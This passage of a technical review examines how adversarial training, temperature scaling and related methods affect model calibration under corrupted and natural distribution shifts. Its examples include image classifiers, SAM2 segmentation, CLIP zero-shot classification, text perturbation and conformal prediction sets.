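| AR-AdaLS applied to the ensemble's average | 4.4% | 4.0% |

Sorting clearly helps on CIFAR-10-C, where one AR-AdaLS network matches an ensemble of five ordinary networks. It helps less on ImageNet-C, where the ensemble does much better than AR-AdaLS.

Simply averaging the predictions of AR-AdaLS networks can lower confidence too far, because each network was already trained to be less confident. On ImageNet-C, the ensemble of AR-AdaLS networks had a higher ECE than the ordinary ensemble. The last method in the table avoids this by comparing the ensemble's averaged confidence with its accuracy to set the labels used to train all five networks.

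AR-AdaLS improves calibration differently from small-radius adversarial training. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy stayed at about 52%, so the improvement came from changing confidence. Qin et al. reduced ECE from 18.2% to 14.2% using groups from an ordinary network, and to 13.2% by recomputing the groups during training. Temperature scaling reached 14.0% with far less work.

The experiments also don't show whether the images have to be sorted by an attack. Qin's group rejected sorting by confidence because a network is nearly certain about almost every training image, but they did not test other measures of difficulty, such as how often separately trained networks disagree. Sorting by disagreement might find many of the same images, since the easily attacked images also had the least stable predictions.

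## Natural shifts and pretrained models

Most of the evidence on shifted data so far comes from image classifiers trained from scratch and tested on artificially corrupted images. In practice, shifts arise naturally, and models often start from large pretrained networks.

### Eight tasks with natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues compared calibration methods on eight image classification tasks with natural shifts. They did not include adversarial training, so their results don't show whether it helps, but the results do provide a baseline that it would have to improve on.

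| Dataset | What changes at test time | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 and Entity30 (photographs) | Sub-populations within each class | 17 and 30 |
| iCam (wildlife cameras) | Location, how common each class is | 182 |
| DomainNet (photographs) | Type of image, how common each class is | 345 |
| CameLyon (tissue slides) | Staining | 2 |
| Chest X-rays | Scanner, patients, how common disease is | 2 |
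| Retinal scans | Equipment, patients, how common each grade is | 5 |
| EMBED (mammograms) | Scanner | 4 |

The study covers 420 models. Some started from random weights and others from pretrained image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. The training methods were ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularization (which rewards less certain predictions), label smoothing combined with entropy regularization, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently.

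Among networks trained from scratch, the combined method had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks when the probabilities were not corrected after training. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. But when Roschewitz and colleagues corrected the probabilities after training, no training method consistently beat cross-entropy.

Adversarial training at large radii improves ECE on corrupted images mainly by lowering confidence, so a correction after training would probably remove that advantage. Small-radius training might keep some of its advantage on a task where it makes the network more accurate.

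The most consistent correction was a version of temperature scaling in which Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the held-out images used to fit the temperature, about one for every ten ordinary images. No class is correct for a texture, so these images presumably push the temperature up. The same textures improved calibration under shift even for mammograms and tissue slides, and the method did at least as well as one designed for shifted data. On several tasks, however, it made calibration worse on unshifted images, much as softer probabilities did in the example with two overlapping classes.

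Pretraining improved calibration under shift with every correction tested, and a further experiment indicated that the pretrained models' larger size was not the reason. The best results overall came from averaging three fine-tuned networks after scaling the temperature of each separately. Adding textures often made these ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence enough.

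A fair test of adversarial training would therefore fine-tune the same pretrained network with and without small perturbations, then fit a temperature to both versions using unrelated images. A network trained from scratch without a fitted temperature would be much too weak a baseline.

### Why gains on corruptions may not carry over

Roschewitz and colleagues support their warning about synthetic shifts by citing Taori and colleagues (2020) and Koh and colleagues (2021). Kireev and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the warning, since their ImageNet-100 networks gained nothing on natural photographs or artworks.

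This is to be expected, because most of the gain on CIFAR-10-C came from noise, whereas a new stain or scanner changes every image systematically. A new sub-population changes the object in the picture, which no perturbation of 1/255 can reproduce.

On four of the eight tasks, the class frequencies also change, which changes the correct probability even for an identical image. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients in the training hospital, and a calibrated model gives a certain scan a 50% chance of showing it. In a hospital where the disease affects 30% of patients, the correct probability for the same scan is 79%, if the disease looks the same in both places. Making the model less sensitive to small pixel changes does not adjust its probabilities for the new class frequencies.

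### Outlining objects in 23 unfamiliar datasets

Zhou and colleagues ran a more recent check on a different task, using SAM2, a pretrained model that outlines whatever object a user clicks on. They fine-tuned part of the model on frames from one video dataset and tested it on 23 others, including street scenes, aerial pictures and video from head-level cameras.

The table compares ways of altering the training images. Every version uses the same decoder, which gives an uncertainty for each pixel. The quality score measures how well the predicted outlines match the true ones, and a lower AURC is better.

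| Training images | Quality | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.9 | 12.3% | 0.102 |
| Random noise | 80.8 | 12.6% | 0.112 |
| PGD | 79.9 | 13.0% | 0.115 |
| Mixed image styles (MixStyle) | 80.4 | 13.3% | 0.100 |
| Generated images aimed at weak domains | 78.2 | 17.2% | 0.111 |
| Learned colour and shape attacks (RUAC) | 81.6 | 11.7% | 0.092 |

PGD training left quality unchanged and made both uncertainty measures worse. Random noise did slightly better than PGD on all three measures, whereas in the MNIST experiments of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, perturbing inputs in the adversarial direction worked better than perturbing them with random signs. The table reports only one PGD setting and no FGSM results, so a smaller radius or a single step might have given a different result.

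RUAC, the method Zhou and colleagues propose, is also adversarial training in a broad sense. One network recolours each object and another bends the image. Both learn to raise the model's loss and to find images where the model's uncertainty doesn't match its errors. The second network bends the labelled outline along with the image, so the label stays correct, whereas FGSM training reuses the original label for the altered image.

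RUAC lowered ECE on 17 of the 23 datasets (p = 0.037), although the average improvement was only 0.6 points. With RUAC, a score for how well uncertainty separates correct image patches from incorrect ones rose from 55.4 to 63.7 on the new datasets but fell from 86.9 to 81.6 on the training dataset.

Changes in colour and shape probably resemble the differences between these datasets more closely than small pixel perturbations do. But resemblance alone can't be enough for good calibration, because the worst ECE came from images that an image generator made to imitate the difficult datasets.

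### Attacks that make CLIP more certain

CLIP has one network for images and one for text. To classify an image, it measures how similar the image is to a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and turns the similarities into probabilities. It can therefore classify images from a new dataset without training on it, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP on 16 datasets with an l-infinity radius of only 1/255. On most of the datasets, all three 100-step attacks they tried made CLIP less accurate but more certain, as measured by the entropy of its predictions.

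Image corruptions usually lower a model's confidence, though by less than they lower its accuracy. An attack keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed, which can move even more probability to a wrong class. A model that becomes less confident on foggy images therefore won't necessarily become less confident under attack.

To counter this, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image network on attacked images and added an uncertainty term to the loss. Like EV-AT, their method (UCAT) treats the outputs as amounts of evidence for each class:

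$$\alpha_k=\exp\left(\frac{c_k+1}{\tau'}\right)$$

Here c_k, which lies between −1 and 1, is the similarity between the image and the description of class k, and τ′ is a constant set to 0.07. The added term penalizes the difference between the resulting Dirichlet distributions for the clean and attacked versions of an image. An attack should then change neither the balance between the classes nor the total evidence.

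The constant τ′ works like a temperature. Suppose there are only two classes, and an image has a similarity of 0.25 to the first and 0.20 to the second. CLIP's own temperature can be as low as 0.01, which gives the first class a probability of 0.993. A temperature of 0.07 gives it a probability of 0.67. The added term therefore compares much softer predictions than CLIP normally makes.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet with two-step PGD at a radius of 1/255, and AutoAttack used the same radius. The accuracies are averages over all 16 datasets.

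| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| The same, plus matching ordinary probabilities | 45.0% | 29.1% |
| The same, plus matching evidence (UCAT) | 54.2% | 30.6% |

Another table in the paper lists the original CLIP's accuracy under AutoAttack as 5.6%, but that figure matches its result under a different attack. Either way, fine-tuning made CLIP far more robust. The evidence term recovered half of the clean accuracy that ordinary adversarial fine-tuning had lost, and raised accuracy under attack by about two points. When τ′ was 0.01, clean accuracy was only 45.0%, so the benefit depends heavily on the softer τ′ setting.

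The evidence on calibration is less detailed. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues trained with ten-step PGD at 2/255 and plotted ECE under AutoAttack at the same radius. They report a lower ECE for UCAT than for the other fine-tuning methods but do not give numerical values. UCAT also restored the expected pattern of higher entropy on attacked images than on clean ones. Neither result shows that UCAT improves calibration on unattacked images from a new dataset.

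Average clean accuracy on the 15 datasets other than Tiny-ImageNet, which supplied the training images, fell from 64.9% for the original CLIP to 52.8% for UCAT. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it fell from 42.7% to 19.3%. UCAT was also less robust there than plain adversarial fine-tuning, with 2.3% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 11.4%. Lu and colleagues explain that their term preserves the relationships between classes that CLIP has learned, which are less reliable on images unlike those from its pretraining. With fine-tuning on the full ImageNet instead, average clean accuracy on the same 15 datasets fell less, to 60.5%.

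These results come from training that is fairly close to FGSM training. Each of the two PGD steps was as long as the radius. If the attack starts from the clean image, its first step is exactly FGSM, and its second can only leave each pixel where it is or return it to its original value. The paper's ablation table isn't separate evidence about FGSM, because its results are identical to those of the two-step runs, although its caption describes the training as one-step.

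### Perturbing text

FGSM adds a small amount to every pixel, which can't be done to words directly. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers and apply an FGSM or PGD step to them. Training on the altered embeddings is useful, although they usually don't correspond to any real token and so couldn't come from text a user typed.

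An attacker can instead reword the text by swapping synonyms, changing punctuation or paraphrasing a sentence, then keep the versions that change the model's prediction most. This needs no gradient, and the result is real text. But epsilon no longer has an obvious meaning, and someone has to check that the correct answer hasn't changed.

*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares PGD-style training on embeddings with SUA-TR, a new method that trains on rewordings. It tests them on answering questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and classifying texts by topic. The topic classification test uses unfamiliar kinds of text.

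| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | PGD on embeddings | Temperature scaling | SUA-TR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Accuracy on altered text | 61.8% | 69.8% | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| | ECE | 14.2% | 15.7% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| Inference | Accuracy on altered text | 69.3% | 75.1% | 69.3% | 77.9% |
| | ECE | 10.9% | 12.8% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Topics | Accuracy on altered text | 74.1% | 80.7% | 74.1% | 83.9% |
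| | ECE | 8.8% | 10.3% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

PGD training made the model more robust and worse calibrated on every task. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point. Assuming the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence hardly changed (88.4% before and 88.8% after for questions). Adversarial training didn't produce the softer probabilities here that the two-class theory predicts. Temperature scaling roughly halved ECE without changing any answers.

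SUA-TR gives each input a score:

$$\text{score}=S-\lambda H$$

S is the average difference between the model's predictions for the original text and for its rewordings, H is the entropy of its prediction for the original, and λ sets the balance between them. The score is high when small changes in wording alter the prediction a lot but the model is still confident. Training penalizes positive scores, so the model has to become more stable or less certain. Like the label smoothing of Qin and colleagues, this method uses sensitivity to determine where confidence should be lower.

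These figures are weak evidence. The experiments section doesn't name the language model or the benchmarks, so nobody could repeat the tests from its description. A central proof is also wrong, because it bounds the worst-case error using the largest change that any rewording can cause, then replaces this with the average change, which is smaller. If one rewording in a hundred reverses the answer and the rest leave it unchanged, the average change is close to zero, but the worst case is still a wrong answer.

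The column relevant to FGSM training is PGD on embeddings, although PGD used several steps rather than one. The SUA-TR results provide little evidence about FGSM because SUA-TR uses a different kind of perturbation and explicitly penalizes misplaced confidence.

### Prediction sets and what they promise

Conformal prediction promises coverage, meaning that its sets contain the correct class with a chosen frequency, rather than calibrated confidence in a single answer.

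For 90% coverage with 99 held-out images, the method in Qian and Xing works as follows:

1. For each held-out image, compute one minus the probability the model gives to the correct class.
2. Sort these 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new image, return every class with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the new image comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold, in which case the set contains the correct class.

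Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated. A network might give 0.99 to every predicted class and be right only 80% of the time. Conformal prediction then lowers the probability a class needs for inclusion until the prediction sets reach 90% coverage, but it doesn't make the 0.99 any more accurate. The guarantee is also an average over images, so coverage could be 100% on the easiest three quarters and only 60% on the rest.

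A prediction set that lists every class always contains the right one, so coverage alone does not show whether the sets are informative, just as a constant forecast can have a low ECE without distinguishing between inputs. The size of the sets shows how much the model has narrowed down the answer.

Distribution shift breaks the coverage guarantee and spoils temperature scaling because both rely on held-out data that resemble the test data. Qian and Xing therefore attack the held-out images too. The guarantee holds again if the test attack is equally strong. If the test attack is weaker, the prediction sets are larger than necessary, and if it is stronger, coverage can fall below 90%. Adding textures before fitting a temperature similarly prepares the correction for harder data but makes it work somewhat less well on easy data.

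In their experiments with a ResNet and a vision transformer, coverage rose with the strength of the attack on the held-out images (radius 8/255 or 16/255), as their theory predicted. The stronger attack also widened the range of test attacks for which coverage stayed between 88% and 92%, whereas under their theorem the range should shift without changing width. The theorem assumes very small perturbations, which may explain the difference.

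A plausible reason adversarially trained networks needed smaller prediction sets under attack is that an ordinary network often gives the correct class of an attacked image almost no probability. To reach 90% coverage, its sets must then include classes with very low probabilities, many of them wrong. The result doesn't show that adversarial training would shrink the sets for images from a new scanner, on which the ordinary network may be just as accurate.

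Qian and Xing also used FGSM to perturb the training, held-out and test images, with training radii of up to 16/255. Catastrophic overfitting could produce the result they report, because a collapsed network could return small sets with 90% coverage under FGSM but lose most of that coverage under PGD. Repeating the test with PGD would show whether the smaller sets reflect real robustness.
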